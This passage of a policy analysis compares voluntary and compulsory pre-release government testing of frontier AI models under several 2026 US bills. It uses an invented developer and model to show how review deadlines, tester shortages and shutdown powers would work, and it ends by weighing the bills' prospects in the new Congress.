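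The AI Kill Switch Act, which is separate from these four bills, would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and an incident is reportable only if it happens outside structured testing. The bill would probably not have covered the breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

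### What happens when the testers run late

If Congress passed the American AI Security Act and Larkfield, the invented developer, gave Tern to the NSA on 1 March, the NSA would have until 31 March to review it, or until 30 April if it extended the review. If the NSA recommended a stronger filter, Larkfield would generally have to install one before releasing Tern. If the government did not finish the review in time, Larkfield could release Tern anyway.

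The deadline protects Larkfield from an official who would rather stall than refuse, but the public bears the risk when testers are scarce. If five developers submitted models in the same month and the NSA could examine only three, the other two could legally reach customers unreviewed.

MONITOR requires approval before release, so a testing backlog would delay companies' releases. Legislators could combine the two rules by allowing a model's release after a missed deadline unless early tests had shown unusual skill at hacking or biology. The choice of rule matters most in the first years of a testing law, when the government would have the fewest trained testers.

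### The case for staying voluntary

Defenders of voluntary testing can cite the bills' own timelines as their best evidence that it is faster. Under the FRONTIER text, officials would have 180 days to write the main regulations, and large developers would have at least a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Changes to the thresholds would take effect at least 180 days after publication. CAISI responded much faster to Mythos Preview in the spring.

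This is a strong argument for keeping the agreements while a law comes into force. It is a weaker argument against passing the law, because companies can keep volunteering in the meantime, and those that do will find the law easier to obey.

Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinion piece about the August framework, accepts that a 30-day review gives institutions time to fix weaknesses before criminals can exploit them. But it warns that the review also gives China 30 days to steal American technology and overtake the United States, and concludes that the only answer to Chinese AI is faster development.

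If that is right, it counts against a voluntary 30-day review as much as a compulsory one, and favors short reviews or none. A 30-day review also need not delay a release by 30 days, since a developer can let testers examine a nearly finished model while its own engineers are still preparing the release. Lehane, by contrast, wrote that technical leadership would matter little if people did not trust AI enough to use it.

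Industry groups add that regulation is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reported. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what testing a few frontier models would cost.

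The shortage of government testers is a more serious difficulty, because a law would not fix it. CAISI has a small budget and has lost staff, so it is doubtful that it could test every frontier model thoroughly, let alone run teams inside each company as SAFE proposes. The voluntary system has the same shortage, but it is harder to see there because no one has to tell outsiders which models the testers skipped. A legal duty to finish reviews by a deadline would at least let Congress see how many the government had failed to complete.

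The most serious worry is that a president could use a power to block models against companies he dislikes. Lutnick's treatment of Anthropic in June makes this easy to imagine. Under MONITOR, officials could refuse approval, and under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Officials might demand an unusually large number of improvements to a company's models because it had annoyed the White House.

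But Lutnick did this under export law, while testing was voluntary. Hashim and colleagues thought MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That is an exaggeration if it refers to the August framework, which developers may ignore, but it fits Lutnick's approval of Fable 5 in June. A testing statute could limit such power by listing the grounds for refusal, setting a deadline and allowing court appeals. It would protect companies only if Congress also stopped officials from using export controls to bypass those limits, and if judges could see the classified evidence.

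### Gottheimer's reply

In Washington on 17 November, Gottheimer argued that voluntary tests could not replace a national security review. He wanted to make sure "we're actually looking at these models before they're deployed". He accepted that outside testing organisations can help developers, but said they lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job, MeriTalk reported.

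His point about clearances is a good argument against relying on the Accord's auditors alone. It also counts against MONITOR and FRONTIER, which rely on independent organisations, unless the government clears those organisations' staff and shares what it knows with them. The argument doesn't apply to CAISI's voluntary agreements, because they already allow classified testing.

Gottheimer's case against those agreements depends on the fact that developers can refuse testing. His bill would make testing compulsory and, unlike the June order, would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. It would also require the NSA to test a model again after substantial changes, so Larkfield could no longer avoid a test by calling Tern's successor an update.

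Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, made a similar argument about independent monitors inside AI companies. He called monitors one of the most promising suggestions, but wanted legislation so that every company would have one. Developers that volunteer for a monitor are likely to be the ones that need it least.

One halfway measure is to make testing a condition of government contracts. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the administration to screen frontier models before release and deny government contracts to companies that failed, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The group wanted CAISI to lead development of mandatory requirements and Congress to create a permanent office to enforce them. OpenAI's blueprint also included a "procurement gate", according to the Institute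 for Security and Technology.

Refusing a contract is a milder penalty than blocking a release, and a president could do it without Congress passing a testing law. But a company that earned nearly all its money from sales to the public would lose little by ignoring the tests. The measure would work best on developers that want defence work, while the public's protection from the others would depend on those companies' commercial plans.

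### The new Congress

By late November none of the federal proposals had become law, Tam noted, although OpenAI had wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. Lieu hoped to pass the kill switch bill in the session between the November elections and the new year. In October some Democrats had feared that Republicans would use the same weeks to rush through their own bill, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

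Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their authority over the subject.

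Lieu, now in the House Democratic leadership, was also drafting what he called "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill". Like Trahan's revision, it would let states go further than the federal rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicted that Democrats would press for legislation on frontier models, but said that divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

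Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. President Trump, who had ruled out licensing under his own executive order, could veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In early December, SAFE had one Republican sponsor.
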